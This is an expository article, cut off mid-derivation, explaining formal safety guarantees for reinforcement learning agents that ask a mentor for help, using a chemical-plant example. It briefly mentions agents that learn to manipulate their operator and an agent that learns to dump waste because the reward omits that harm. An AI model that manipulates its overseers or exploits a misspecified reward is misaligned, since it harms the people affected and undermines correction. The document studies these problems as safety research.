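# Formal safety guarantees for reinforcement learning agents that can ask a mentor for help

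## Agents, mentors and mistakes that cannot be undone

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from the results of its own actions. The program is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is called the environment. At each time step the agent observes the state of the environment, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how well things went. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation, and the agent learns by improving its policy. Most algorithms do this by trial and error. They try the available actions and gradually come to favour the ones that led to the most reward. This is fine for board games but dangerous when a mistake can't be undone, such as giving a patient a lethal dose of a drug.

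An agent can skip some of these trials if it can ask a mentor for help. The mentor is a person or trusted policy that chooses or shows an action when the agent asks, and a query is a time step at which the agent asks. The mentor is sometimes called an "advisor" or "demonstrator", and querying is sometimes called "deferring" or "delegating". For example, the mentor could be a surgeon who stands by while a machine operates, or a driver behind the wheel of a car that mostly drives itself.

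In one example, an agent controls a reactor in a chemical plant. Once a minute it reads the temperature, the pressure and the composition of the feed (the state) and sets how much reagent goes into the reactor (the action). A minute in which the product meets specification earns a reward of 1, and any other minute earns 0. Most wrong doses spoil only one minute's product, but a few start a runaway reaction that destroys the plant, after which every reward is 0. The mentor is an experienced operator in the control room. When the agent queries the mentor, the operator sets the dose and the agent records it. The horizon, T, is 1,000,000 decisions, or just under two years of running.

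The ruined plant is a trap, a state from which no policy can recover good long-run reward. The dose that ruined it is a catastrophe. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses that word for any irreparable harm, such as a crashed robotic vehicle, a serious medical error or discriminatory sentencing.

### Two environments that no agent can tell apart

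Without the operator, no agent can be guaranteed to do well in every world it might face. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) proves this with two small worlds. In world A, the agent starts in state s₁ and receives a reward of 1 per step as long as it takes action a. If it takes action b, it moves to state s₂ and stays there with a reward of 0, whatever it does next. World B is the same with a and b swapped. The agent may know all of this, but it does not know which world it is in.

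Before the first step, the agent has seen nothing that differs between the worlds, so it picks a with the same probability p in both. In world B, a is fatal, so with probability p the agent loses the reward from all T − 1 later steps. Its expected loss against a policy that takes the right action is therefore at least p(T − 1). In world A, b is fatal, and the expected loss is at least (1 − p)(T − 1). These two losses add up to at least T − 1, so for any p the agent's expected loss is at least (T − 1)/2 in one of the worlds, or about half a million rewards over a million steps.

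This loss is the agent's regret, which is the reward of a reference policy (here, the best policy for the world in question) minus the agent's reward. Learning does not reduce the regret, because an agent that chooses wrongly finds out which world it is in only from the first reward afterwards, when the choice cannot be undone. More computing power does not reduce it either, because the argument holds however much the agent can compute.

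A known safe action does not by itself ensure low regret. Suppose the agent knows that a third action, c, gives a reward of 1/2 and leaves the choice between a and b open. An agent that always takes c never enters a trap, but it collects only half the reward of the best policy. Its regret is therefore still about T/2, no better than if it had chosen between a and b by coin toss.

Marcus Hutter made this argument in 2000, before there was a theory of mentors, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, a study of an idealized general-purpose agent. He described two environments in which the system's first output sends it permanently to heaven or to hell, and concluded that "No single system can perform well in both environments". Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics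 via Asking for Help*. They point out that the agent can neither neglect an untried action, since it may lead to paradise, nor risk taking it, since it may lead to disaster.

Most regret theorems avoid the problem by assuming that no mistake is permanent. Some require that the agent can reach every state from every other state. Others reset the agent at the start of each episode, which for the plant would mean rebuilding it after every explosion. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) gives the example of a driving agent with "only one car to burn", which gets no such reset. Kosoy adds that algorithms with low regret under such assumptions, over a broad enough class of environments, eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they have a phase of random exploration. If the plant's agent tries a random dose one minute in a hundred, and one random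 dose in ten is destructive, the plant has a 1-in-1,000 chance of blowing up each minute and about a 1-in-24,000 chance of lasting the first week.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a stronger result that covers far more than two toy worlds. They study asymptotically optimal agents, whose performance converges, in every computable environment, to the best still attainable from the agent's current position. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, infinitely often. As a result, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes permanently impossible for the agent to bring about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or so incapacitated that it can no longer cause its destruction. The theorem relies on a "No Heaven" assumption that no course of action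 in the true environment brings near-maximal rewards forever, but the paper reports that every asymptotically optimal agent known at the time is destroyed or incapacitated even without this assumption.

### What a mentor supplies

Kosoy concludes that the agent needs prior knowledge of its environment, and that this knowledge already exists for any task a person can do. The difficulty is getting it into the algorithm. Engineers could try to write it down as a formal specification, but much of it would be lost because human knowledge is complex and partly intuitive. A mentor instead provides this knowledge one action at a time.

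In the two worlds, a single query at the first step is enough. The operator, who knows the plant, takes a in world A and b in world B. The agent copies that action for the remaining 999,999 steps, and its regret is 0 in both worlds. The impossibility proof now fails at its first line, because the operator's choice makes the probability of a at the first step differ between the worlds.

A mentor who chose actions at random would be no help, so every theorem has to account for the mentor's quality. Kosoy assumes that the mentor never enters a trap and takes the best action with at least some small probability. Under these assumptions, the agent can perform close to optimally even if the mentor does not. Both papers by Plaut and co-authors allow a poor mentor, but measure the agent only against that mentor. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*,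 assume only that the mentor's policy is on a countable list of policies the agent considers possible, and they also measure the agent against the mentor.

In a real plant, exactly the same temperature, pressure and feed hardly ever recur, so the agent needs some way to infer the right dose at 81.3 degrees from the operator's dose at 81.2. Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume local generalization, meaning that the mentor's action in one state is nearly as good in a similar state, and their algorithm asks for help in unfamiliar states. Kosoy's agent, like Cohen and Hutter's, instead has a set of world-models, each a hypothesis about how the environment responds to actions. The agent starts with a probability for each world-model and revises the probabilities as observations come in. Without one of these assumptions, or another in their place, the operator's answer about one state would be worthless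 in the next.

### How to read a bound

A bound on expected regret limits only the average regret over the randomness in the environment and in the agent's own choices. For the plant, this average can hide the risk of a disaster, which matters most. An expected regret of 1,000 may mean that the agent spoils about a thousand minutes of product in every run, or that one run in a thousand ends with an explosion in the first minute while the other 999 are flawless.

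A guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ fails in at most a fraction δ of runs. Cohen and Hutter give a guarantee of this type, and designers can make δ smaller by making the agent more pessimistic. When a guarantee holds with probability 1, the exceptions have probability zero, but in this literature such guarantees often describe only what happens in the limit. Cohen and Hutter prove with probability 1 that the agent's policy comes to be worth at least as much as the mentor's, and that the probability of a query goes to 0. These guarantees are asymptotic, so they don't bound how long either result takes, and the agent could make a million bad decisions at the start without violating them. Cohen and Hutter say that finite bounds would be preferable.

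The rest of the notation describes growth. A quantity is O(√T) if some constant C keeps it below C√T for all large T. The notation leaves out C, which can matter more than the rest of the formula. With C = 1, a regret bound of this form allows the plant's agent to lose 1,000 rewards. With C = 1,000, it allows a loss of 1,000,000, which is the most the agent could lose anyway, so the bound guarantees nothing. Where a theorem leaves its constants unknown, the worked figures for the plant set them to 1 and are labelled accordingly. These figures show how a bound scales and are not forecasts.

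A quantity is o(T), or sublinear, if it grows more slowly than T, so that its average per step goes to zero. It is subconstant if the total itself goes to zero as T grows. The gap between the two is large, as a few sample bounds show (all constants are 1, except in the linear row, which repeats the loss from the two worlds):

| Bound on the total | Total at T = 10,000 | Total at T = 1,000,000 | Average per step at T = 1,000,000 |
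|---|---|---|---|
| T/2 (linear) | 5,000 | 500,000 | 0.5 |
| T/ln T (sublinear, barely) | 1,086 | 72,382 | 0.07 |
| √T (sublinear) | 100 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 1/√T (subconstant) | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.000000001 |

A sublinear total is good enough for spoiled product but nearly worthless for explosions. If the chance of destroying the plant is 1/√T at each of T steps, that chance goes to zero as T grows. At a million steps it is 0.001, but the plant survives all million steps with probability 0.999^1,000,000, which is less than one in 10^434. If 1/√T instead bounds the total chance over all million steps, the plant survives with probability at least 99.9%. Plaut and colleagues therefore require in the 2024 paper that the total risk beyond the mentor's own go to zero, while ordinary learning theory requires this only of the average.

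T is the planned length of the run, which the designers know when they set the agent's parameters. The total risk is smaller for agents with longer planned runs, but it does not shrink during a run, because a risk already taken does not go away. An agent built for a million steps has to be more careful at each step than one built for ten thousand. In the last row of the table, the permitted risk per step falls from one in a million to one in a billion.

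Some theorems use discounted rewards instead of a fixed horizon T. They multiply a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is below 1, and 1/(1 − γ) serves as the horizon. For the plant, a horizon of one million steps corresponds to γ = 0.999999. In Kosoy's regret theorem, which has this form, regret grows as the 3/4 power of 1/(1 − γ).

### Four questions to put to a theorem

Two theorems about agents that ask for help can look much alike and guarantee quite different things. Four questions bring out the difference.

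1. What quantity does the theorem bound? It may be lost reward, the chance of a catastrophe, the chance of some particular event, or the number of queries. The agent that takes the harmless action c for ever has no catastrophes and dreadful regret.

2. Relative to whom? The reference may be the mentor or the best possible policy, and it also matters where the reference starts. Suppose the agent destroys the plant at the first step. Against an operator who runs an identical, intact plant from the beginning, its regret is 999,999. Against an operator who takes over the ruins, its regret from then on is zero, because nobody can earn anything there. Lattimore and Hutter use the second comparison in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), and remark that an agent which walked into an inescapable "hell" would count as optimal. Hutter had earlier defended a similar count as the fairer one, on the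 ground that one should not blame a system too much for a single decision it had no information to get right. As a verdict on the agent's skill that is reasonable. The owner of the plant will want the first comparison.

3. Over what time? A guarantee may cover one episode, a fixed horizon T, the whole life of the agent, or only the limit of infinite time.

4. Under which assumptions? These concern the mentor, the environment and what the agent knows at the outset. Cohen and Hutter need the true environment to be among the agent's world-models, and Plaut and co-authors need a dependable measure of how far the present state is from earlier ones.

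The guarantees themselves come in six kinds:

- A regret bound limits how much reward the agent loses against a named reference policy.
- A catastrophe bound limits how far the agent's chance of getting through the whole horizon without an irreparable error falls short of the mentor's.
- A precedent bound gives a probability of at least 1 − δ that the agent, in its whole life, never causes an event of a stated class to happen for the first time, unless the mentor chose the action.
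- An imitation bound, such as Cohen and colleagues prove, caps the probability of any event that would have been unlikely with the mentor acting throughout.
- A query bound limits how often the agent asks.
- An asymptotic guarantee fixes what the agent's performance or its rate of queries tends to in the limit.

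## Regret: how much worse than the mentor or the optimum

Regret is a reference policy's reward minus the agent's. This definition leaves open which policy is the reference, which states it acts in, and how to add up the rewards. Depending on these choices, an agent that has blown up its plant can have a regret of nearly a million, of one, or of less than zero.

### Two plants or one

Call the reference policy ρ. The agent passes through states s₁, s₂, … and takes actions a₁, a₂, …, and r(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s. If ρ runs alone from the same starting state, it passes through states of its own, s′₁, s′₂, …. This gives two definitions of regret over T steps, where E stands for the expected value and the sums run from t = 1 to T:

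Regret on the reference's states = E[ Σ r(s′ₜ, ρ(s′ₜ)) − Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Regret on the agent's states = E[ Σ r(sₜ, ρ(sₜ)) − Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Regret on the reference's states compares two identical plants, one run by the reference and one by the agent. Regret on the agent's states uses only the agent's plant. For each minute, it compares the reward from the agent's dose with the reward that the reference's dose would have earned in the same state, ignoring later rewards.

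Either sum can also run forever if rewards are discounted. Multiplying the total by 1 − γ then scales it to between 0 and 1. The result, called normalized regret, is roughly an average per step. With γ = 0.999999, a normalized regret of 0.01 corresponds to about 10,000 lost rewards.

Suppose that the operator never endangers the plant but spoils one minute's product in ten, and so earns 0.9 per minute on average. The best possible policy earns 1. The agent also earns 1 per minute for 100,000 minutes, about ten weeks, and then blows up the plant. Its regret is:

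| Reference | Scored on | Total over T = 1,000,000 | Discounted, γ = 0.999999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy | its own states | 900,000 | 0.905 |
| Operator | the operator's own states | 800,000 | 0.805 |
| Best policy | the agent's states | 1 | 0.0000009 |
| Operator | the agent's states | −9,999 | −0.0095 |

In the last row, the agent beats the operator by almost 10,000 in total reward. It earns 0.1 more per minute for ten weeks, then 0.9 less in the minute of the explosion, and both score 0 after that. In this example, changing the reference from the best policy to the operator shifts the result by at most 100,000, while changing the states shifts it by 800,000 or more.

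Plaut and colleagues define regret as the reward the mentor would have earned in the mentor's own states minus the reward the agent earns in its own. They split it into two parts by adding and subtracting the reward the mentor would have earned in the agent's states. State-based regret is the loss from being in worse states than the mentor, and action-based regret is the loss from acting worse than the mentor in the states the agent reaches. For the exploded plant, the state-based regret is 809,999 and the action-based regret is −9,999, which add up to the 800,000 in the table. They classify Cohen and Hutter's reward guarantees as taking the agent's earlier errors as given, so an explosion no longer counts once it has happened.

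It is possible to charge the agent for the explosion without running a second plant. Kosoy proves that normalized regret against the best policy equals a sum over the agent's own states:

Regret = Σ γⁿ E[ V(sₙ) − Q(sₙ, aₙ) ]

Here the steps count from n = 0. V(s) is the most that any policy can earn from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the most that any policy can earn after taking action a there, both normalized. In the example every term is zero except at the explosion, where V is 1 and Q is 0. The discount at that minute is 0.905, which matches the top row of the table. So regret can be measured at the agent's states, provided that the loss counted for each action includes all the reward it makes impossible later. The calculations in the two lower rows are wrong because they include only the next minute.

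Discounting has little effect on the regret from an early explosion, as the table shows, but a large effect on the regret from a late one. If the agent is certain to destroy the plant after 5,000,000 minutes (nine and a half years), its regret over the first 1,000,000 minutes is zero. Its discounted regret is 0.0067, so the agent would satisfy a bound of 0.01.

### A mentor who is merely sane

Kosoy's regret theorem compares the agent with the most demanding reference, the best possible policy evaluated on the states that policy itself reaches, with discounted rewards. Its assumptions about the mentor are weak in one respect and strong in another.

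The environment in the theorem is a finite Markov decision process. It has finitely many states and actions, and the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and action. For the plant, this means rounding the temperature to, say, the nearest degree. Kosoy defines a mentor's policy as ε-sane if it meets two conditions in every state:

- Every action that the mentor might take preserves long-run value. Formally, each such action maximizes the limit of Q(s, a) as γ goes to 1.
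- The mentor takes some optimal action with probability greater than ε. "Optimal" here means best for every discount factor close enough to 1.

In the limit, any loss that ends after a finite time doesn't count, so the first condition excludes only traps. An operator who mistakenly shuts the plant down for a day every week can be sane, but one with a one-in-a-billion chance of giving the fatal dose is not.

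The word "sane" comes from an earlier version of the theorem, in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017). That paper relaxes a previous assumption that the mentor takes the optimal action more often than any other. This weakens the regret bound, which in the usual undiscounted terms grows as T^(3/4) instead of T^(2/3). With constants of 1, that is 31,623 units of lost reward over a million steps instead of 10,000. The paper also lets the agent see the reward, which was hidden in the previous setting.

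The 2017 version also covers "corrupt" states, in which neither the mentor nor the reward signal is reliable, such as when the agent has learned to manipulate its operator. The guarantee still holds if the mentor never moves from an uncorrupted state to a corrupt one and some nearly optimal course of action also avoids corrupt states. Kosoy concedes that this assumption is still unrealistic for humans. It also makes the theory unsuitable for an AI meant to prevent catastrophes, because the mentor must already be able to avoid them all.

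Part of the proof sets aside all states that the agent cannot reach from the start. This doesn't limit the result to environments in which the agent can always get back to where it was, though a commenter on the post, michaelcohen, suspects that it does. In the two worlds from the introduction, the agent can get from s₁ to the trap s₂ but not back, so the trap is still there after the unreachable states are removed.

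### How the agent decides when to ask

The agent in the 2019 paper starts with N hypotheses, all equally probable. Each one is a pair: a model of how the plant responds to each dose, and a model of how the operator behaves in such a plant. One of the pairs must be true, and the operator must be ε-sane under every one of them. The agent knows the reward function. It divides time into blocks of B steps and proceeds as follows:

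1. At the start of a block, the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities. This is posterior sampling, a standard way to explore.
2. At each step, it looks up an optimal action under that hypothesis, one that the operator would take there with probability above ε.
3. It tests whether the action is safe. If any remaining hypothesis gives the operator zero probability of taking this action in this state, the agent queries the operator. Otherwise it takes the action itself.
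4. It updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, using the new state and, after a query, the operator's action.
5. It discards every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η, and rescales the rest.

If the agent discards the hypothesis it is following, for the rest of the block it takes any action that passes the test and queries the operator when none does.

The safety test assumes that the operator is sane and so never gives a fatal dose. Any dose the operator might give is therefore not fatal. The agent doesn't know exactly what the operator might do, but if the operator might give a dose under every remaining hypothesis, and one of those hypotheses is true, that dose is safe.

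In the two-world example, the procedure takes one query in total. Suppose the agent draws world A, under which it would take action a. The operator never takes a in world B, so the agent asks. If the operator then takes a, the agent can rule out world B, where that choice had probability zero. Action a passes the test at every step from then on.

Real evidence is usually noisy, so it can lower a hypothesis's probability to one in a billion without ever ruling it out. Such a hypothesis could keep the agent asking for help forever. This is one reason for step 5, which Kosoy describes as letting the agent take calculated risks. Misleading observations could make the agent discard the true hypothesis, and the safety test would then guarantee nothing. The probability of discarding the true hypothesis is at most η(N − 1), averaged over which hypothesis is true.

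The agent can also beat its mentor under this procedure, because it relies on the operator to learn what is safe but chooses among the safe actions by their reward. Suppose there are five harmless doses and only one makes good product. An operator who picks a dose at random is ε-sane for any ε below 1/5 and earns 0.2 per minute. An agent that always asked would earn the same, and its normalized regret would be 0.8 however long it ran. Kosoy uses a similar example to show that constant delegation guarantees no meaningful regret bound. An agent that works out which dose is good can give it every minute. The agent of Plaut and colleagues never observes a reward, so it has no grounds for preferring any action to the mentor's, and its regret is naturally measured against the mentor's performance.

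### What the bound is worth

Under these assumptions, the agent's normalized regret against the best policy is at most

C · Ξ · (1 − γ)^(1/4), where Ξ = ( N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + |A|) · (t̄ + 1) )^(1/4).

C is an unspecified constant, and |A| is the number of actions. A repairable mistake loses at most about t̄ rewards. Formally, t̄ is the average over the hypotheses of the largest rate at which any state's value V changes as the discount factor varies between γ and 1.

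The exponent 1/4 comes from a compromise between four kinds of loss. Take N = 10 hypotheses, ε = 0.1, five doses, t̄ = 9 and 1 − γ = 10⁻⁶, a horizon of a million minutes. Kosoy's formulas then set the threshold η to 0.043 and the block length B to 24 minutes. With the constant in front set to 1, the losses are:

| Source of loss | Bound, averaged over the hypotheses | In the example |
|---|---|---|
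| The agent discards the truth | ηN | 0.43 |
| Blocks end in poor but repairable states | t̄/B | 0.38 |
| The agent follows a wrong hypothesis | √((1 − γ)B ln N / η) | 0.04 |
| Queries disturb a block | (1 − γ)B ln N (1/ε + \|A\|) / η² | 0.45 |

The last two rows rest on an argument about information. When a wrong hypothesis makes the agent lose reward, the rewards differ from what the hypothesis predicted, and the agent learns from the difference. It also learns from every query, because it only asks when the hypotheses disagree about what the operator might do. The agent's initial uncertainty is ln N, which limits how much it can learn and therefore limits both kinds of loss.

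Lowering the threshold η makes the agent less likely to discard the truth, but it increases the losses in the last two rows. Longer blocks reduce the loss from poor final states, but they also increase the last two losses. The best compromise shrinks η in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4) and lengthens B by the same factor, so that all four losses shrink at that rate. The designers have to choose both settings for a particular horizon. If they left η fixed, the possible loss from discarding the truth would remain a fixed share of the total, however long the run.

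In the example, the four losses already add up to 1.3, although normalized regret cannot exceed 1. This sum also bounds only the average regret over ten hypotheses, and the regret under any one of them could be ten times the average. Kosoy's formula accounts for this with a further factor of N, which is why N⁶ appears under the fourth root. The formula gives Ξ ≈ 136 and, with C = 1, a regret bound of about 4.3. (C need not equal the constant in front of the four losses.) The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about regret for a plant with a two-year horizon. The safety test's guarantee is also weak at these settings, because the bound on the probability of discarding the truth is 0.39.

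The bound falls below 1 at a horizon of 345 million minutes, or about 660 years. It falls to 0.01 only when 1 − γ is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷, a horizon of about 66 billion years. A smaller C would also lower the bound, but C would have to be below 0.0024 to give a bound of 0.01 over a million minutes.

The bound is weak mainly because of the number of hypotheses. With two instead of ten, Ξ is 9 and the bound at a million minutes is 0.29, which is low enough to be informative. If the designers are instead unsure about 20 independent yes-or-no facts about the plant, there are about a million hypotheses, and the bound falls below 1 only at a horizon of around 3 × 10³⁹ minutes. The mentor's skill matters much less. If the operator finds the optimal dose once in a thousand minutes instead of once in ten, Ξ less than triples. The number of states does not appear in the formula, although Plaut and colleagues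 describe the bound as linear in it. It can affect the bound only indirectly, through t̄ and through the number of hypotheses that a larger plant calls for.

The agent would not necessarily do badly, because the theorem gives only an upper limit on regret, and the same agent has no regret in the two worlds. But the theorem is not a basis for certifying a plant.

*Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard et al., 2019) gets a better rate from a different kind of help. Instead of asking a mentor to pick actions, the learner specifies a policy and requests a rollout, a sample of the transitions that this policy produces. The plant would presumably need a good simulator for this. In a large class of environments with traps, the algorithm achieves what the paper calls an active regret of O(√T) while requesting only O(log T) transitions. With constants of 1, that is 1,000 lost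 rewards and about 14 transitions over a million steps. In experiments on small grid worlds, it did better than R-Max and UCRL, two standard algorithms that explore by making optimistic assumptions about what they have not tried. But the regret bound contains a parameter, γ*, that depends on the particular environment, so a designer who doesn't yet know the environment can't work out in advance how strong the guarantee is. Plaut and colleagues contrast this with their own bound, which is the same for every environment that meets their assumptions.

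### What fits inside a small regret

Even a theorem that guaranteed a normalized regret of at most 0.01 over a million minutes would allow the agent to lose 10,000 units of reward. An accident that shuts the plant for a day reduces the total by at most 1,440, so the guarantee would allow six such accidents.

A longer horizon allows more accidents in total. If total regret may grow as T^(3/4), with a constant of 1, there is room for 21 day-long shutdowns in a million minutes and 3,905 in a billion. The average loss per minute falls from 3.2% to 0.56%, so the agent counts as learning, but the people who live next to the plant will probably care more about the number of accidents.

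Brief harm adds even less to regret, however severe it is. This is a well-known feature of such definitions, and it came up in a discussion of the setting that preceded the merely sane mentor. That setting called an event "avoidable", roughly, if some policy earns close to the best possible reward and, with probability tending to 1, keeps the event from happening for a time D that grows faster than the horizon. One reader objected that getting hit in the face with a brick before the third round would count as avoidable even if that policy stood still in round two and got hit.

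The objection fails as stated because the reader set D to a single round. The definition requires D to outgrow the horizon, and over such a long time the brick in round two does count. But the reader was right about the other half of the definition, the nearly optimal reward, which is a regret condition. One brick reduces the total reward by a limited amount, so its effect on the average shrinks toward zero as the horizon grows. Only a lasting failure lowers the average enough to keep the agent from approaching the optimum. If the plant releases a toxic cloud that puts twenty people in hospital and stops production for an hour, the agent's normalized regret over a million minutes rises by at most 0.00006.

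A heavier penalty does not fix this, because rewards in these theorems lie between 0 and 1, so a harm that lasts one minute can reduce the total reward by at most 1. The designers could make the harm relatively worse by making all the other rewards nearly equal, but a regret of 10,000 would still allow 10,000 minutes of the worst thing that can happen. They can fix the problem by making the reward depend on past injuries. If the state records that someone has been hurt, and every later reward is 0, then an injury is a trap by definition. Low regret then requires the agent to avoid injuries, to the extent that a bound on regret also limits the chance of a trap. But the operator must also never risk an injury, or the operator no longer counts as sane.

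Regret does not measure harm that the designers did not think to include in the reward. Suppose the reward depends only on the amount of product, and the plant makes slightly more when it releases untreated waste into the river. The best policy releases the waste every minute, and so does an agent with zero regret. Compared with an operator who treats the waste, the agent has negative regret, so by this measure it outperforms the operator.

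Kosoy's safety test does not help here, even though it lets the agent take an action on its own only if the operator might take it too. The theorem also requires the operator to take an optimal action more than a fraction ε of the time, where "optimal" refers to the reward as the designers wrote it. With ε = 0.1, an operator who releases the waste in eleven minutes out of a hundred meets this condition, and the agent may learn to release it in all hundred. The theorem does not apply if the operator always refuses.

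## Bounding the total probability of catastrophe

An agent with small regret can still have accidents. In the 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues leave out reward. Their agent aims only to get through all T steps without a catastrophe about as reliably as the mentor would.

### Survival as a product

The payoff μₜ(sₜ, aₜ) is the probability that action aₜ in state sₜ causes no catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened before. The chance of surviving the whole run is the product of the payoffs:

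μ₁(s₁, a₁) × μ₂(s₂, a₂) × … × μ_T(s_T, a_T)

The steps need not be independent, because each step's payoff already assumes survival up to that step. If the plant receives one dose a minute and each dose has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying it, the plant survives a million minutes with probability 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 37%.

The agent never observes a payoff. For example, an operator can see that the plant is still standing, but not whether the last dose had a 1% or a 0.001% chance of destroying it. The agent gets feedback only when it asks for help in a state s and sees the mentor's action π(s), where π is the mentor's policy. The payoffs may change from step to step, and an adversary may choose the states.

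The excess risk is the extra risk that the agent adds to the mentor's, summed over the run:

Excess risk = E[ Σ μₜ(sₜ, π(sₜ)) − Σ μₜ(sₜ, aₜ) ]

This sum also limits the difference between the two survival probabilities. Suppose the mentor's payoffs over two steps are 0.99 and 0.99, and the agent's are 0.98 and 0.97. The differences add up to 0.03. The survival probabilities are 0.9801 and 0.9506, which differ by 0.0295. The difference between the products is never larger than the sum, as long as the agent's payoff does not exceed the mentor's at any step, because each step's difference is multiplied by payoffs from the other steps, which are all at most 1.

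When the mentor is bad, the difference in survival probability between mentor and agent is small however bad the agent is. If the operator had only a 1% chance of saving the plant, an agent certain to destroy it would be 0.01 worse. For this reason, the later versions of both papers also bound the logarithm of the ratio of the two survival probabilities, which is infinite for such an agent. But in the 2025 paper, that bound has an extra factor of 1/μ₀, where μ₀ is the lowest payoff of any action in any state. If the worst possible dose leaves the plant a one-in-a-thousand chance, the bound is a thousand times larger, and if that dose is certain to be fatal, the bound doesn't apply. The figures below are for the bound on the sum, which doesn't have this factor.

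### Rare mistakes are not enough

Suppose the agent makes √T mistakes in T steps, which is respectable for a learning algorithm, and each mistake has a 1% chance of destroying the plant:

| T | Mistakes | Average risk per step | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.0001 | 37% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.00001 | 0.004% |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.000001 | about 10⁻⁴⁴ |

The average risk goes to zero while catastrophe becomes nearly certain. An agent that made only ln T mistakes would also destroy the plant eventually, though it would take much longer. To keep the probability of catastrophe from approaching 1, the average risk must shrink at least as fast as 1/T. If the agent adds a risk of c/T at every step, the plant survives with probability about e⁻ᶜ, however long the run.

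Plaut and colleagues therefore require the excess risk (the regret in this model) to be subconstant. They contrast this with *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Barman et al., 2023), which bounds the geometric mean of the payoffs. The geometric mean in the middle row of the table is 0.99999.

If the number of mistakes keeps growing with T, the probability that each one causes a catastrophe has to shrink faster than the number grows. This requires an assumption that makes such low-risk mistakes possible.

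### Reusing an answer in a similar state

That assumption is local generalization. For some constant L, and for all states s and s′ at every step t:

| μₜ(s, π(s)) − μₜ(s, π(s′)) | ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖

Both payoffs on the left are for state s. The first is for the action the mentor would take there, and the second is for the action the mentor would take in s′. The right-hand side is L times the distance between s and s′.

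In the plant example, suppose one unit of distance is the full temperature range of 100 degrees, and L is 1. An answer from 0.1 degrees away (0.001 units) then adds at most 0.001 to the risk.

The mentor may still switch abruptly from one action to another, but both actions must be about equally safe at the switching point. Suppose the operator gives a large dose below 80 degrees and a small one above. An agent that reused the operator's answer from 79.99 degrees at 80.01 degrees would give the large dose, so the large dose can be at most 0.0002 riskier there than the small one. A plant where the large dose is harmless at 79.99 degrees and causes an explosion at 80.01 violates the assumption unless L is enormous.

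Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar case in the 2025 paper. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry similar cancer risks, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, local generalization could fail for an encoding that treats size as one ordinary dimension. They answer that a better encoding would put the two spots far apart. The agent needs only the distance from the present state to the nearest of certain earlier ones, not the encoding itself or the value of L, although measuring that distance reliably is an open problem.

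Learning theorists more often assume Lipschitz continuity, which here means that the risk of any fixed action changes by at most L per unit of distance. If the mentor always takes the safest action, this implies local generalization with constant 2L. The mentor's action from s′ is at most L·‖s − s′‖ riskier in s than in s′. In s′, it is at least as safe as the mentor's action from s, which is itself at most L·‖s − s′‖ riskier there than in s. Using the mentor's action from s′ in s therefore adds at most 2L·‖s − s′‖ to the risk of the mentor's own action in s.

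Without local generalization, the payoff could be 1 whenever the agent matches the mentor and 0 otherwise, so the first mistake is always fatal. The 2024 paper proves that in that case, an agent that rarely asks for help cannot avoid catastrophe, even if the mentor's policy is simple and the states are random.

### When the agent asks

The algorithm combines a default learner, which predicts what the mentor would do, with a familiarity test. In its basic form there are two actions, such as a large and a small dose. The learner starts with a list of candidate policies, all with equal weight. At each step:

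1. The learner proposes an action. It chooses each action with a probability equal to the total weight of the candidates that favour it.
2. The agent searches its stored answers for the nearest state in which the mentor took the proposed action.
3. If that state is more than ε away, or there is no such state, the agent asks. It takes the mentor's action and stores the state and the action.
4. Otherwise the agent takes the proposed action.
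5. With probability k/T, whether or not the state is familiar, the agent also uses the mentor's answer to train the learner. Every candidate that disagrees with the answer has its weight divided by e, and the learner then rescales all the weights.

Suppose ε is 0.1 degrees, and the operator has given the large dose at 79.95 degrees and the small dose at 80.30. At 79.99 the learner proposes the large dose. The nearest matching answer is 0.04 degrees away, so the agent gives the dose without asking. If the learner had proposed the small dose, the nearest matching answer would have been 0.31 degrees away, and the agent would have asked. The closer answer at 79.95 would not have counted, because an answer supports only the action that the mentor took.

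The test doesn't catch every mistake. At 80.02 the operator would give the small dose. If the learner proposes the large one, the agent goes ahead because the stored answer at 79.95 is close enough. But by local generalization, this mistake adds at most 0.0007 to the risk.

### Counting the mistakes and pricing them

The proof adds up the excess risk by asking at which steps there can be any. If the learner proposes the mentor's action, the agent takes that action whether it asks or not, and the excess is zero. If the learner proposes a different action in an unfamiliar state, the agent asks, and the excess is again zero. That leaves wrong proposals in familiar states. Each of these adds at most L·ε, because the mentor took the proposed action in some state within ε. It follows that

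Excess risk ≤ (expected number of wrong proposals) × Lε.

A learner that saw the mentor's answer at every step would make on the order of d·ln T + 1/σ wrong proposals, where d and σ describe how hard the mentor is to predict. This learner sees only a random fraction k/T of the answers, so its mistakes can be T/k times as numerous. In the version of the 2025 paper that the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published in 2026, Plaut and colleagues set

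ε = T^(−1/(n+1)) and k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

where n is the dimension of the state space, or how many numbers describe a state. The two factors then become:

- Number of mistakes: T^(1/(2n+2)) · (d ln T + 1/σ)
- Cost of each mistake: L · T^(−2/(2n+2))

The cost falls by twice the exponent with which the mistakes grow. The product is the bound in their Theorem 6, up to a constant factor:

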